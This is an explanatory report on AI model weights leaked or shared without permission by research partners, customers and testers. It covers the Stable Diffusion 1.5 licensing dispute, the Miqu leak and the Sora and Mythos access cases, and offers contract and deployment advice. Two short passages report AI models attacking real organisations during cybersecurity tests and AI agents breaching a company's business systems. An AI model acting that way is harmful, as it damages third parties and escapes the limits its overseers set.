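# Unauthorized AI model releases by partners and early-access customers

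## What counts as an unauthorized release, and how partners come to hold unreleased models

Organisations that train AI models usually share them before launch. Recipients include research partners, customers who want to try the product, artists, security testers, and contractors who measure what the model can do. An unauthorized release occurs when a recipient publishes the model, or gives outsiders access to it, without the organisation's agreement. At least six cases or alleged cases are publicly known. The earliest dates from August 2022, when Stable Diffusion, which makes images from text descriptions, reached the message board 4chan shortly before its official launch. The latest dates from April 2026, when members of a private online forum were using Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had offered only to selected companies.

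The originating developer is the organisation that trained the model and claims the right to decide on its release. A recipient is anyone who gets the model, or access to it, before the public does. These roles are usually obvious, but they may not be in a joint project, where two partners can each believe the decision is theirs.

### Weights, checkpoints and quantized copies

A modern AI model consists of a fairly short program and a very large file of numbers. Training adjusts those numbers until the model performs well, and the finished numbers are called weights. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* describes them as billions of parameters that represent the model's knowledge. Anyone who has the file can run the model on suitable hardware, without an account or any contact with the developer. According to Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion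 Launch Announcement*, Stable Diffusion used under 10 GB of memory on a consumer graphics card, so a gaming PC could run it.

Developers save a model's weights at intervals, and each saved version is a checkpoint. Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5 are two checkpoints of one model. The distinction matters in contracts because partners may hold several checkpoints, and permission to publish one does not settle whether they may publish the next.

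A quantized copy stores the same weights at lower numerical precision, which makes the file smaller and lets it run on cheaper machines. Meta reduced its 405-billion-parameter Llama model from 16 bits per number to 8 so that it would fit on a single server, according to a company announcement quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's weblog. That cuts the size of the weights from about 810 GB to about 405 GB. The model usually loses a little quality but may still be very good, so a developer should not be reassured that only a quantized copy got out.

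A weights file can be copied like any other file, whatever its precision. After a download link for LLaMA, an earlier Meta language model, appeared on 4chan, the security news site CyberScoop found the model easily available through various torrents. A torrent passes a file directly between its users' computers, so Meta could not remove the model by getting a single server taken down. The developer also loses control over how the model behaves. In a joint paper summarised in Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026), Microsoft and NVIDIA warn that organisations holding the weights can alter or remove a model's safety behaviour, and that the provider's safeguards "are no longer universally enforceable".

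How much a leak matters depends on what the developer planned to do with the model. Stability AI was days away from publishing Stable Diffusion when the model appeared on 4chan, so the company lost control over the timing and little else. A developer that never meant to publish its model permanently loses all control over who can use it.

### Hosted access

With hosted access, the weights stay on machines that the developer or its cloud provider controls. The recipient sends requests through a website or an API (an interface that lets one program call another) and gets back only the answers.

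The developer can therefore turn the model off. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to keep two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, from all foreign nationals. In response, Anthropic shut off both for every customer, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that the company restored Fable 5 worldwide about two weeks later. Anthropic could not have shut off the models if customers had held the files on their own disks. Hosting also lets the developer see how people use the model, which is how Anthropic could ban accounts that misused Claude, its main line of models.

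However, the switch only stops future use and can't retrieve what users have already generated. The developer also has to know whom to cut off. *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that the forum group had used Mythos Preview continuously since its release and still had access when the story appeared.

### Three tests for an unauthorized release

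Plenty of events get the label "leak", and a developer needs different defences against different ones. An event counts as an unauthorized release if it meets all three of these conditions:

1. Someone other than the originating developer made the model available to others.
2. That person had lawful possession of the weights, or lawful access to a hosted model, beforehand.
3. The developer had not agreed.

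The first condition rules out the developer's own mistakes. In March 2026, Anthropic revealed that it was testing an unannounced model by leaving material in a publicly accessible data store, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing 'step change' in capabilities*. This exposed information about the model, but no outsider got the model from it. The condition also rules out leaks by the developer's own staff. Those can do just as much damage, but the remedies lie in internal security and employment law, not in agreements with partners. It can take a while to find out which kind of leak has happened. When a model called "miqu-1-70b" appeared online in January 2024, some people suspected that the French company Mistral had leaked it on purpose. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, then attributed the leak to an "over-enthusiastic employee" of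 an early-access customer, according to The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse*.

Theft by outsiders fails the second condition. Abdullahi (2026), in *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says*, describes how AI agents reportedly got into the company's business systems through third-party software. Such an intruder has signed nothing and has no account that the developer could have limited in advance. The developer chose to give a recipient access, and the recipient has usually accepted some terms or at least could have been required to. The definition excludes outsiders because contracts and access controls can only constrain recipients.

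The third condition excludes people whose licence allows them to pass a model on. This makes Stable Diffusion 1.5 hard to classify. Runway, which had worked on the model, published this checkpoint in October 2022. In *Legal issue(s)*, a discussion thread on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, julien-c recorded that Stability AI had called it a leak of its intellectual property and asked for its removal. In the same thread, Runway's chief executive denied any breach, and Stability withdrew the request. If Runway was entitled to decide whether to publish the checkpoint, the release was not unauthorized.

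It is unclear whether other cases meet the second condition. Nobody has publicly identified who put LLaMA on 4chan. Futurism reasoned that it was most likely someone with early access, since Meta had meant the model only for selected testers. That is a sensible guess, but a thief who broke into an approved researcher's computer could have made the same post. The source of the August 2022 Stable Diffusion leak is also unclear. AI Incident Database's *Incident 314* lists it as a reported leak without naming a leaker. Stability's chief executive, Emad Mostaque, called the leak "unfortunate" in a TechCrunch article quoted by Mind Matters (2022), but did not say there who was responsible.

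Claude Mythos Preview is a different kind of borderline case. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that the group got in with the credentials of a forum member who worked for an Anthropic contractor, and Quiroz-Gutierrez adds that the group guessed where the model was located. The worker clearly had lawful access to something, but it is less clear whether that access covered this model. If it did not, the case is partly an intrusion. It still belongs with the others for practical purposes because the weak point was a partner's account.

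### How a recipient comes to hold a model

Joint research is the route that developers are most likely to overlook, because nobody hands anything over. Patrick Esser of Runway and Robin Rombach of the university LMU Munich led the work on Stable Diffusion. Stability AI trained the model on its own cluster of 4,000 processors, and the open research communities EleutherAI and LAION gave support. Researchers in such a project may have the weights because they helped to make them, so there is no delivery date that would naturally prompt a lawyer to ask for a signed agreement.

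In a gated release, the developer sends the weights only to applicants it has approved. Stability AI did this in 2023 with SDXL 0.9, an image model. Researchers had to apply through Hugging Face with an account under their academic email address and accept the *SDXL 0.9 Research License Agreement*, which forbade them to distribute or host the model without the company's written consent. Meta's stated process for LLaMA was stricter, since the company said that it would approve researchers case by case. Either way, the developer screens applicants only once, before giving them the weights. Each approved applicant then has a complete copy, and an academic email address shows where applicants work but very little about what they will do with the model.

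Customers get models through early deployment. Some insist on running the software on their own machines, often to keep confidential data on their premises, so the developer has to give them the weights. The weights then sit on the customer's network, within reach of employees the developer has never met. The technology for controlling weights after delivery is immature. In September 2026 the company OPAQUE proposed an open standard for locking weights to approved hardware, but its public demonstration used synthetic evidence and no real chips (Pogorelec, 2026, *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*). Early customers do not always need the weights. Those who tried Anthropic's unannounced model in March 2026, for example, were testing a product of a company that keeps its weights to itself.

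Companies give individuals, sometimes volunteers, early access to a model to test its creative uses and its safety. Volunteers with a grievance have less to lose than corporate customers if they leak that access. The artists who tested Sora, OpenAI's video generator, had accepted an invitation to be "early testers, red teamers, and creative partners", according to their open letter, quoted in TechRadar's *OpenAI’s Sora video generator (briefly) leaked in protest by early users*. (Red teamers attack a system to find its weaknesses.) In November 2024 some of them opened their access to the public to protest how OpenAI treated them, as Goldman (2024) reported in *OpenAI’s Sora video tool was leaked by a group of artists*. OpenAI said participation was voluntary and that testers only had to use the tool responsibly and keep confidential details private, according to The Decoder's *Artists leak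 OpenAI's Sora video model to protest unpaid work* (2024).

Contracted evaluation gives outside specialists access to models that may never go on sale. Anthropic's partner Irregular was involved in cybersecurity tests of several models, including an internal research model not meant for the public. Hamit (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, describes how a configuration error left those tests connected to the open internet, so the models attacked real organisations. This was not an unauthorized release, since nobody passed a model to anyone, but it suggests that an evaluator's technical set-up deserves the same scrutiny as its staff. Anthropic promised more rigorous checks on its testing partners' infrastructure.

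### The documented cases

The second-to-last column shows the earliest step at which a different decision might have prevented the release. For the two cases where the leaker is unknown, the entry is based on the assumption that an approved recipient was responsible.

| Date and model | Recipient | What got out | Step that failed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2022, Stable Diffusion before launch | Unknown | Weights | Choosing who receives weights (assumed) | AI Incident Database |
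| October 2022, Stable Diffusion 1.5 (**disputed**) | Runway, research partner | Weights | Agreeing who may release | julien-c |
| March 2023, LLaMA | Unknown, probably an approved tester | Weights | Choosing who receives weights (assumed) | Futurism |
| January 2024, Miqu | Employee of a Mistral customer | Weights, as a quantized copy | Choosing who receives weights | The Decoder |
| November 2024, Sora | Artists in a test programme | Hosted access, for a few hours | Controlling accounts | TechRadar |
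| April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview | Worker at a contractor | Hosted access, for a private group | Controlling accounts | SiliconANGLE |

Six cases are too few to estimate rates, and these are the ones that drew attention. A recipient who quietly passed a file to a friend or a competitor would not appear in a table like this.

### The order of decisions

A developer has several things to settle before sharing a model, and the order matters because early mistakes are hard to repair.

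1. Agree with any research partner who may release the model, and which checkpoints the agreement covers. The time for this is before training, while neither side has anything to publish.
2. Decide who receives the weights, and whether hosted access would serve the recipient just as well.
3. Write the access agreement, the contract that sets what a recipient may do with the model or the account.
4. If the weights must go to a customer, make them hard to copy there. Confidential computing may help: it uses processor features that keep code and data encrypted in memory and prove to a remote party what software is running.
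5. Put a fingerprint, a hidden feature unique to one recipient, into each copy before it leaves, because nobody can add one to a file that has already gone.
6. Where access is hosted, control the accounts, including those of the recipient's own contractors.
7. Prepare the response to a release in advance: whom to ask for a takedown, what to acknowledge in public, and who has the authority to switch off access on a weekend.

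## Agree who may release the model: the dispute over Stable Diffusion 1.5

Before they start training, partners who build a model together should agree who may release it. If the groups behind Stable Diffusion made such an agreement, nobody has published it. Runway and Stability AI argued publicly over the release of version 1.5.

No court appears to have ruled on that dispute. The fullest account of how the partners worked together comes from a different case, *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited* (2025), in which a photo agency sued Stability in the High Court in London over copyright and trade marks. Part of the claim depended on who had released the first versions of Stable Diffusion, so Mrs Justice Joanna Smith examined the partners' emails and chat messages from the summer of 2022.

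### How three groups came to share one model

The method existed before Stability was involved. In December 2021 Rombach, who worked in Björn Ommer's CompVis group at LMU Munich, and Esser of Runway helped write a paper on latent diffusion. A diffusion model makes a picture by starting from random noise and removing the noise step by step. Latent diffusion does this on a compressed version of the picture, which needs less computing power and allows higher resolutions. CompVis put its code and trained weights online the day after the paper appeared, and an updated model followed in April 2022. Getty and Stability agreed in court that Stability was not responsible for that model.

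Stability became involved when Mostaque agreed to let Rombach and another CompVis researcher use a cluster of Amazon machines that Stability had at its disposal. The judge described this as an agreement between Mostaque and Rombach, and mentioned no terms about who would own the resulting model or decide on its release. Ommer credited the extra computing power and training examples with making the group's model one of the most powerful of its kind.

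Accounts differ on what else Stability contributed. Ommer told Forbes that the company "jumped on this wagon only later on", according to PetaPixel's *'So Many Things Don't Add Up'* (2023), and Mostaque replied that Stability had repeatedly described itself as one collaborator alongside LMU and Runway. In its launch announcement, Stability AI credited Esser and Rombach with leading the work, but also claimed a contribution from its lead developer, Katherine Crowson, and said that more than 10,000 people were testing the model and making 1.7 million images a day with it. The judge thought a later chat between Stability employees suggested that the company had done more than pay for the machines, but found it inconclusive about how much more.

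The partners discussed releases in chat before the launch. On 26 July 2022 Mostaque wrote that the model would go out on both CompVis's and Stability's GitHub pages. Christoph Schuhmann of LAION, the group that assembled the training data, asked why they shouldn't release a further version at once. Mostaque answered that he did not trust "model checkpoint proliferation ahead of launch" and added "after launch all good". He saw spare checkpoints as a risk, but his answer only covered the period before the launch. Someone at Runway could fairly have concluded from it that later checkpoints would not need much guarding.

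Two weeks later Apolinário Passos, apparently an engineer at Hugging Face, suggested giving CompVis's research model a different name. Stability was building a public service called Stable Diffusion, with safety filters, and CompVis was about to publish the research model under the same name for anyone to run without them. Passos warned that if somebody made something horrible with the research model, the public would blame the service. The partners launched the model as Stable Diffusion anyway.

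Versions 1.1 to 1.4 came out on or around 22 August 2022, on CompVis's GitHub and Hugging Face pages. The Stability GitHub page that Mostaque had envisaged did not exist yet. Stability announced the release, linked to the CompVis pages, and offered version 1.4 through DreamStudio, its image-generation website. The weights came with a licence, CompVis' *CreativeML Open RAIL-M* (2022), whose copyright line reads "Robin Rombach and Patrick Esser and contributors". It doesn't mention Stability, Runway or the university.

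### The checkpoint that Stability held back

Stability AI promised optimized versions and other variants "in the coming period" in its *Stable Diffusion Public Release*, but gave no dates. By October, version 1.5 had still not appeared, and people were impatient.

Meanwhile Stability was under political pressure. In a letter reproduced by Vote Smart, the Californian congresswoman Anna Eshoo complained to two senior US officials about the "unsafe release" of Stable Diffusion and urged them to use any powers they had, including export controls, to deal with it. She held Stability responsible because it had attached its name to the model, even though the files were on CompVis's pages and the copyright line named two researchers.

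The dispute played out in a Hugging Face thread that julien-c had opened on the site's behalf, but Stability did not explain the delay there. Commenters who had read a linked article concluded that the company was worried about pornography and faked pictures of celebrities, and one blamed Eshoo directly. They were inferring Stability's motives, but what the company did next fits their explanation. Version 2.0, released that November, was trained on data the company had filtered for sexual content. Meyer (2022), in *Stable Diffusion's push to develop A.I. 'art' technology is like a sprint*, reported that the new version made sexual images and pictures of celebrities harder to produce, and that users were divided over it.

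Stability also had commercial reasons to want control over the timing. In mid-October Mostaque said that DreamStudio had more than 1.5 million users. Current Analysis' *Stability AI Raises $1 Billion and the Ire of Competitors* (2022) put Stability's valuation at about $1 billion and described Runway as a competitor that was building Stable Diffusion into its own features. Nobody has shown that these interests caused the delay. But people will doubt a partner that cites safety while competing with them, which is a reason to agree on a release procedure while relations are good.

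Partners can easily disagree, with reasonable arguments on both sides, about whether holding back Stable Diffusion 1.5 would have protected anyone. The argument against the delay is that version 1.4 was already out. Its safety filter checked pictures after the model had made them, and as one commenter pointed out, people had quickly learned to turn it off. Anyone who wanted to make abusive images already could, so the delay only denied them whatever improvement there was between the two checkpoints. The argument for it is that users can unlock less in a model that has seen little sexual material in training, and a company planning to train one has good reason not to release another unfiltered version first.

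Runway published the checkpoint on its own Hugging Face page. According to the page's edit history (Hugging Face, 2022), a member of Hugging Face's staff created the model's description on 20 October 2022, so the upload was hardly secret. The page carried the same licence as the August versions.

Stability then asked for the model's removal. Hugging Face had not yet received a formal legal request and said it did not know what agreements existed between the two companies, "if any". It marked the page as having disputed rights, reserved the option of disabling it, and invited both companies to explain themselves publicly.

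Cristóbal Valenzuela, Runway's chief executive, described Stable Diffusion 1.5 as a continuation of the latent diffusion research that Runway had "created and published". He named Esser and Rombach as the developers, pointed to the open licence, denied any breach of intellectual property, and thanked Stability for "the compute donation to retrain the original model". The word "donation" suggested that providing the compute did not entitle Stability to control the model's release.

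Stability's lawyers then withdrew the request without giving a public reason, and Hugging Face closed the thread. Turing Post's *Runway Chronicles* inferred that the companies had resolved their disagreement, while a commenter in the thread guessed that Stability had feared bad press and had sorted out its confusion about the licence. Stability may also have decided that a takedown was pointless because thousands of people already had the file. Companies sometimes drop valid claims, so the withdrawal is weak evidence of who was right.

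### The best case for each company

Nearly every public document from the time supports Runway's position. Its researcher was one of the two people who led the work and one of the two named in the copyright line. The project built on research that predated Stability's involvement. On its GitHub page, CompVis thanked Stability for "a generous compute donation", and Stability directed the public to that page in its announcements, apparently without objecting to the word "donation". When The Verge asked about the model in September 2022, Mostaque said that a "research institute" was releasing it. If a research institute could publish versions 1.1 to 1.4, it is hard to see why Stability alone should decide whether to release 1.5.

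This reasoning has gaps. The copyright line names Esser, not Runway, so Runway's rights would depend on Esser's employment contract and on what he had agreed with LMU. Rombach, the other named owner, joined Stability at some point that autumn, and Runway has never said publicly that Rombach approved the release. The words "and contributors" in the copyright line could also cover Stability's staff.

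Stability's best argument is that 1.5 was unreleased, and publishing four checkpoints does not commit anyone to publishing a fifth. Stability had provided the machines, by Runway's own account, and was the company facing questions from Congress. On this view, Runway benefited from the Stable Diffusion name while Stability received the complaints. One commenter in the thread made the point more crudely, asking why Runway had not at least called the model something else. If the partners had agreed to wait, even informally, Runway broke that agreement, regardless of what the copyright line said.

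Stability's later statements make its position less clear. In the Getty case it described its investment in CompVis as speculative, and its lawyers said there was no sign that "anything came in return for it other than goodwill". This is hard to reconcile with the idea that Stability gained ownership of the model by providing cluster time. But the argument only concerned versions 1.1 to 1.4, and the partners may have made a new arrangement afterwards. Stability AI (2023) told a US House committee in May 2023 that it had "collaborated with research partners" on the release. Two months later Brooks (2023), testifying for the company in the Senate, said that in 2022 Stability "took over the exclusive development" of Stable Diffusion.

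The testimony gives only the year of that takeover. If the takeover happened before 20 October and Runway had agreed to it, Stability was probably right to call the upload a leak. If the testimony refers to the work on version 2.0, it has no bearing on 1.5. Stability AI's *Stable Safety* refers to versions "developed exclusively by Stability AI", which implies that some versions were not.

On the public record Runway has the stronger position. One signed page could reverse that, and nobody has produced one.

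### What the High Court decided

Getty wanted to hold Stability responsible for versions 1.1 to 1.4, including the copies on CompVis's pages. It relied on emails in which Mostaque wrote of "our" image model and described the CompVis researchers as "part of team stability now". The judge at the High Court of Justice thought this was how collaborators talk and did not show that Stability controlled the release. She gave more weight to the August announcements, which stressed the leading role of CompVis and Runway, and to the code and weights being on CompVis's pages under a licence naming Rombach and Esser. She treated Stability's links to those pages as information about where to find the model, not as publication of it.

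The judge concluded that Stability had no direct liability for the releases on the CompVis pages. The finding is narrow because Getty had expressly given up any argument that Stability was jointly liable with CompVis, which left only the question of whether Stability itself had published the files. For the kinds of claim Getty was making, even commissioning or directing someone else's release would not have made Stability directly liable. The evidence was also thin. One witness confirmed that the files were on CompVis's pages, and otherwise the judge had to rely on documents.

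The court did not decide who owned Stable Diffusion 1.5 or who was entitled to publish it. Getty had removed that version from its claim before the trial. In her account of the background, the judge called it a "further, unofficial" version released around October 2022. People who cite the judgment as evidence against Runway rely too heavily on the word "unofficial". The judge also did not rule that Rombach and Esser owned the earlier weights. She recorded their names as evidence of who was behind the release.

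Stability escaped direct liability partly because it did not run the pages, but that also left it with no practical say over what CompVis put there. It did accept responsibility for the versions it offered through its own services. A partner that wants a joint agreement to give it a veto over publication should expect outsiders to use that veto as evidence that it was responsible for what was released.

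Stability had settled these matters by the time it launched version 2.0 on 24 November 2022. It trained the model from scratch, without the 1.x weights, using a new set of training images and a different text encoder (the component that turns the words of a prompt into numbers). It published the files on its own GitHub and Hugging Face pages, under a licence that named it as a copyright owner. Rombach was on its staff by then. In court, both sides accepted that Stability was responsible for this version. Reaching that position took a whole new training run, which costs more than agreeing a contract.

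### Whether the open licence had already given permission

One commenter in the thread opened by julien-c argued that nobody could steal or leak version 1.5, or any other model based on Stable Diffusion, because the licence lets everyone distribute derivatives. The commenter said 1.5 was a derivative of an openly licensed model because it was made by further training 1.2, which came from 1.1.

The first step is sound. The licence published by CompVis treats any model "created or initialized by transfer of patterns of the weights" of the original as a derivative. That includes a model trained from an earlier checkpoint, so 1.5 was a derivative if the commenter was right about its ancestry. Clause 2 also grants everyone a permanent, irrevocable right to distribute "Derivatives of the Model", with no exception for unpublished ones.

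The argument is wrong about whose rights that clause gives away. The grant comes from "each Contributor", which means the licensor and anyone whose work the licensor received and built into the model. A games studio might download version 1.4, train it on its own artwork and keep the result on its own servers. Under clause 2, Rombach and Esser have agreed in advance not to object if somebody distributes that model, but the studio has not, because it never submitted its work to them. If an employee posted the studio's weights online, the August licence would be no defence against the studio.

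Clause 4 also suggests that the licence doesn't give everybody an unlimited right to every derivative. It lets someone who modifies the model set "additional or different license terms" for the modified version as a whole, as long as those terms keep the original restrictions on use, such as the ban on exploiting minors. That permission would be pointless if everybody could already use the modified version without limit. The commenter seems to have been thinking of copyleft software licences, which require anyone who distributes a modified version to offer it on the same terms, whereas this licence requires only the use restrictions to carry over.

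The licence doesn't create a duty to publish, either. Clause 4 begins with "You may", and its conditions apply to people who choose to distribute. Responsible AI Licenses' *BigScience Open RAIL-M License*, which explains a related licence, describes the whole family of licences as "designed to permit" the distribution of derivatives. Clause 7, the only clause about newer versions, requires users to make reasonable efforts to run the latest one but doesn't require anybody to produce or release one. Stability said in an August announcement that more versions were coming, but the licence did not make that an obligation.

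Runway could have hosted its own copy of version 1.4 on the day it came out, without asking anyone, because the public already had that file under the licence. But Runway had version 1.5 through its work on the project, so its right to publish that version depended on what the partners owned and had promised each other.

Runway has a better argument in the licence's wording than the one in the thread. The licence defines a contribution as any work of authorship that its owner intentionally submits to the licensor, in electronic, verbal or written form, for inclusion in the model. The owner can prevent this by marking the material in writing as "Not a Contribution". Rombach and Esser were the named licensors. If Stability's staff sent them code for the 1.x models without that marking, Runway could say that Stability had licensed the code to everyone. Stability would answer that 1.5 was a separate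 model, and that paying for computers is not authorship. It is hard to say who would win, but a company that shares work with partners under a licence like this can avoid the question by using the marking.

Two other clauses of the licence matter to people who find a disputed checkpoint online. Clause 8 gives no right to use the licensors' names or suggest their endorsement, even to people who may share the weights. The clause protects the licensors, and Stability was not named as one. Under clause 9 the licensor gives no warranty of title, so if Runway had no right to publish 1.5, the people who downloaded it had no promise from anyone that its licence was valid.

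### What to settle before training starts

The partners need to decide who owns the weights. Their agreement should cover every checkpoint saved in the project and every model trained from one, because "the model" is too vague and a list of version numbers will leave out versions nobody has planned yet. It should bind institutions as well as individuals. The Stable Diffusion licence named two people with different employers, one of whom then went to work for Stability. Calling the weights "jointly owned" isn't enough, since copyright laws differ on whether one co-owner may license a work without the others.

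The agreement should cover approval to publish in a separate clause, and partners should approve each checkpoint individually. The clause could read: "No partner may publish a checkpoint, or give it to anyone outside the project, until the named person at each partner has approved that checkpoint in writing." Under that clause, everyone would have known in October 2022 whether the upload was a breach.

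Whoever runs the repository decides in practice what goes on it, so a shared account that needs two people to publish is better than one partner's page. But a partner with its own copy can always open another page, as Runway did. The partners can still control the name, so they should agree who may release something called Stable Diffusion, and whether a partner who publishes alone must use a different name. Two weeks before the launch, Passos suggested separating the names, which was late but would still have helped.

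The agreement should have a separate line on what the funder gets for providing computing time, because the funder and the researchers are likely to remember this differently. The funder might get credit in the announcement, early access, a right to delay publication or exclusive ownership. Researchers who accept the computing time as a gift should get that in writing, and a funder that expects control should object the first time somebody thanks it for a donation.

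Disagreement about safety is the hardest part. As another commenter in the thread noted about takedowns in general, an unjustified delay usually does less damage than an improper release, which nobody can take back. That favours letting any partner stop a release. But an unlimited veto would effectively make the most nervous partner the owner, and academics who can never publish their work have a real grievance.

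A veto with a time limit is a sensible compromise. The objecting partner would have to state the harm it expects and the changes it plans, and would get a fixed period, say 60 days, to make them. Stability released version 2.0, which was trained on filtered data, 35 days after Runway's upload. A 60-day clause would have covered that wait and required Stability to tell Runway what it was waiting for. After the deadline, an outside reviewer chosen in advance could decide whether to release the model. The partners could also let any partner that still wants to publish the model do so alone, under another name.

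Partners can fill in the table with these decisions at their first meeting. The fallbacks are suggestions, and projects whose models have more dangerous capabilities than an image generator should use stricter ones.

| Decision | Agree before training | Fallback if partners disagree | Stable Diffusion 1.x |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who owns the weights | Named institutions, for all checkpoints and models trained from them | Nobody licenses them alone | Licence named two researchers "and contributors" |
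| Who approves a release | One named person per partner, in writing, for each checkpoint | No release | No published rule |
| Who runs the repository | Shared account, two people needed to publish | Files stay private | CompVis ran the 1.1–1.4 pages, Runway the 1.5 page |
| Who may use the name | One owner, with conditions for the others | A partner publishing alone picks a new name | Research model and Stability's service shared a name |
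| What funding buys | A list: credit, access, delay or ownership | Credit only | Described by Runway and CompVis as a donation |
| What happens if one partner thinks a release unsafe | Written reasons and a fixed delay | Outside reviewer decides | Stability delayed, Runway published |

Many projects won't discuss release rights until training is under way and several partners already have checkpoints. The partners should then list who holds which checkpoint and sign an agreement covering every checkpoint before the next training run begins. Before a run, the funder has the most leverage because the researchers need its machines, and the researchers have the most reason to insist on a time limit for any veto. If the partners still can't agree, they should at least write down which checkpoints are in dispute and keep them off any machine that one partner controls alone.

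## Decide who receives the weights: Miqu and other leaks by recipients

Once the partners know who may publish a model, they have to decide who else gets a copy before launch. The first question is whether each recipient needs the weights at all. Customers who ask for them often have a narrower need, such as privacy, that the developer may be able to meet another way.

### Hosted access, encrypted deployment or plain weights

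With hosted access, every prompt leaves the customer's network, and the customer has to trust whoever receives it. UA.News' *Study finds secret leaks in AI service chains*, which relays a report by Ars Technica, describes a test of that trust by HD Moore, chief research officer at the security company Dragos. Moore sent nearly 2 million requests to AI services and planted secrets in them, such as cloud passwords and private web addresses. Each secret went to only one provider, so when somebody used it, he knew where it had leaked. He found signs of compromise at at least three hosting companies. Attackers tried hundreds of his Amazon keys, some within hours.

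Moore advised organisations to run models on their own machines where they can, which is a good reason for a customer to want the weights. The reason is weaker for a customer who deals directly with the developer, because many of the problems he found arose at companies that resell access to other people's models. His second recommendation was to go straight to a major provider. That only helps if the developer is trustworthy. Moore also traced visits to his secret web addresses to the systems of a Chinese AI laboratory. These visits followed about two-thirds of the requests to the laboratory's models that he had marked "no data collection".

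Customers with the weights also know that nobody can switch the model off. Mistral used this as a selling point in October 2026 for Le Chonk, its openly published trillion-parameter model, according to The Geek's *Mistral выпустила Le Chonk с триллионом параметров и открытыми весами*. It would appeal to customers who lost access to Anthropic's models overnight in June 2026. The developer of an unreleased model wants to be able to switch it off, because that is most of the control it has left after sharing the model.

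Some customers want to fine-tune the model, which means training it further on their own examples. Anyone with the weights can do this privately and however they like. A developer can also fine-tune a model for the customer and host the result, as xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, seems to have done for his other businesses. KrebsOnSecurity's *xAI Dev Leaks API Key for Private SpaceX, Tesla LLMs* (2025) describes how an xAI employee left an access key on the code-sharing site GitHub. The key gave access to at least 60 private models, some of them apparently fine-tuned on SpaceX or Tesla data. GitGuardian, a company that looks for exposed passwords, warned the employee on 2 March 2025, but the key still worked on 30 April. This was the developer's own mistake, but a customer's employee could make the same one. xAI could have ended the exposure in a minute by cancelling the key, but hosting a model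 only helps in this way if someone is responsible for cancelling leaked keys.

Speed is less often a good reason to run a model locally than customers expect. Doing so avoids network delay, which might matter to a factory controlling machinery. But a large model needs expensive hardware, and the developer's data centre will often respond faster than any hardware the customer can afford.

Encrypted deployment is a compromise in which the developer installs the weights on the customer's machines in a form that only approved hardware can unlock.

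| | Hosted access | Encrypted deployment | Plain weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where prompts go | To the developer or its cloud provider | Stay with the customer | Stay with the customer |
| Offline use | No | Until the key needs renewing | Yes |
| Fine-tuning | If the developer offers it | If the developer's software allows it | Any kind |
| Speed | Depends on the network and the developer's capacity | Depends on the customer's approved hardware | Depends on the customer's hardware |
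| Can the developer stop use? | Yes, at once | Yes, if the protection holds | No |
| What a careless employee can give away | A password, which the developer can cancel | A locked file, if the protection holds | The model |

Before sending plain weights, a developer should ask whether a model that is already public would do the job. OpenAI published two in August 2025 under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, and its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes them as customizable. In an announcement quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI's GPT-OSS Is Already Old News*, the company said that people should be able to modify their own AI and that "the privacy benefits are obvious". A bank could test its confidential documents on a public model in its own building and try the unreleased model over the network with invented documents. This won't satisfy every customer, but fewer will need the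 unreleased weights.

### The Miqu leak

On or about 28 January 2024, an account called "Miqu Dev" uploaded a model of about 70 billion parameters, named "miqu-1-70b", to Hugging Face. The same day, an anonymous user, possibly the same person according to VentureBeat, posted a link to the files on 4chan. The uploader didn't name the model's developer but told users to format their prompts as they would for Mistral's models. Maxime Labonne, a machine learning scientist at JP Morgan, wondered whether "miqu" was short for "MIstral QUantized".

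Miqu's performance attracted attention. One tester reported a score of 83.5 on EQ-Bench, a test of emotional intelligence, higher than every model except OpenAI's GPT-4. Other results were less impressive. TechBriefly (2024) describes a test on German data protection exams in which Miqu answered 17 of 18 questions correctly, while Mixtral, which Mistral had already published, answered all 18.

Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, blamed an employee of an early-access customer in a post on X on 31 January. He described the leaked file as a quantized and "watermarked" copy of an old model. Mistral had wanted to start working quickly with "a few selected customers", so it had retrained the model from the published weights of Meta's Llama 2 as soon as it got access to its whole computing cluster. The main training finished in September 2023, on the day Mistral released its first public model, Mistral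 7B, so the leaked model was about four months old.

Mensch also described it as a model that Mistral had "trained and distributed quite openly", which seems inconsistent with giving it to only a few selected customers. He may have been playing down the leak, or Mistral may have shared the files informally because it was in a hurry. If Mistral did share them informally, the employee might not have considered the model very secret.

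The leaked copy ran on modest machines. The EQ-Bench tester had used a version stored at roughly four bits per weight. At four or five bits, a model of this size takes about 35 to 44 GB, compared with 140 GB at 16 bits. In *Might consider attribution*, a discussion on the model's Hugging Face page, one user said it answered short prompts in under a minute on a $30-a-month rented server with no graphics processor.

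Mistral did keep the more precise version. Users in the same discussion begged Mensch for the 16-bit weights, and some pointed out that people had already converted the leaked files back to 16 bits. Conversion makes the files easier to train further, but it can't restore the detail lost in quantization. A developer that sends out only quantized copies will probably keep a slightly better model than the one that leaks.

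Nobody has published the customer's name, the contract or any penalty. One commenter asked Mensch to name the "ex-employee", but no name followed, and the "ex-" seems to have been a guess. The case can't show that contracts fail to prevent leaks, because nobody outside the two companies knows what this contract said. The customer might have forbidden its staff to copy the file, or it might have put the file on a shared drive.

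The case shows that choosing a company carefully is not enough. Mistral had only a few early customers and had selected them itself, yet an employee of one of them still put the model online. A developer should therefore ask the customer for the names of the people who will be able to copy the weights, and refuse to share them if the customer names only a department.

Through luck or good sense, Mistral had sent out a model that it had since improved on, so Mensch could joke about attribution instead of demanding that the files be removed. A developer that must send weights should send the oldest and weakest model that lets the customer do its work. Even that model may leak before the developer has finished testing it. An angry commenter told the people asking for more that an early-access model might have had deep flaws, and that Mistral presumably had a reason for not releasing it.

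### Gated releases

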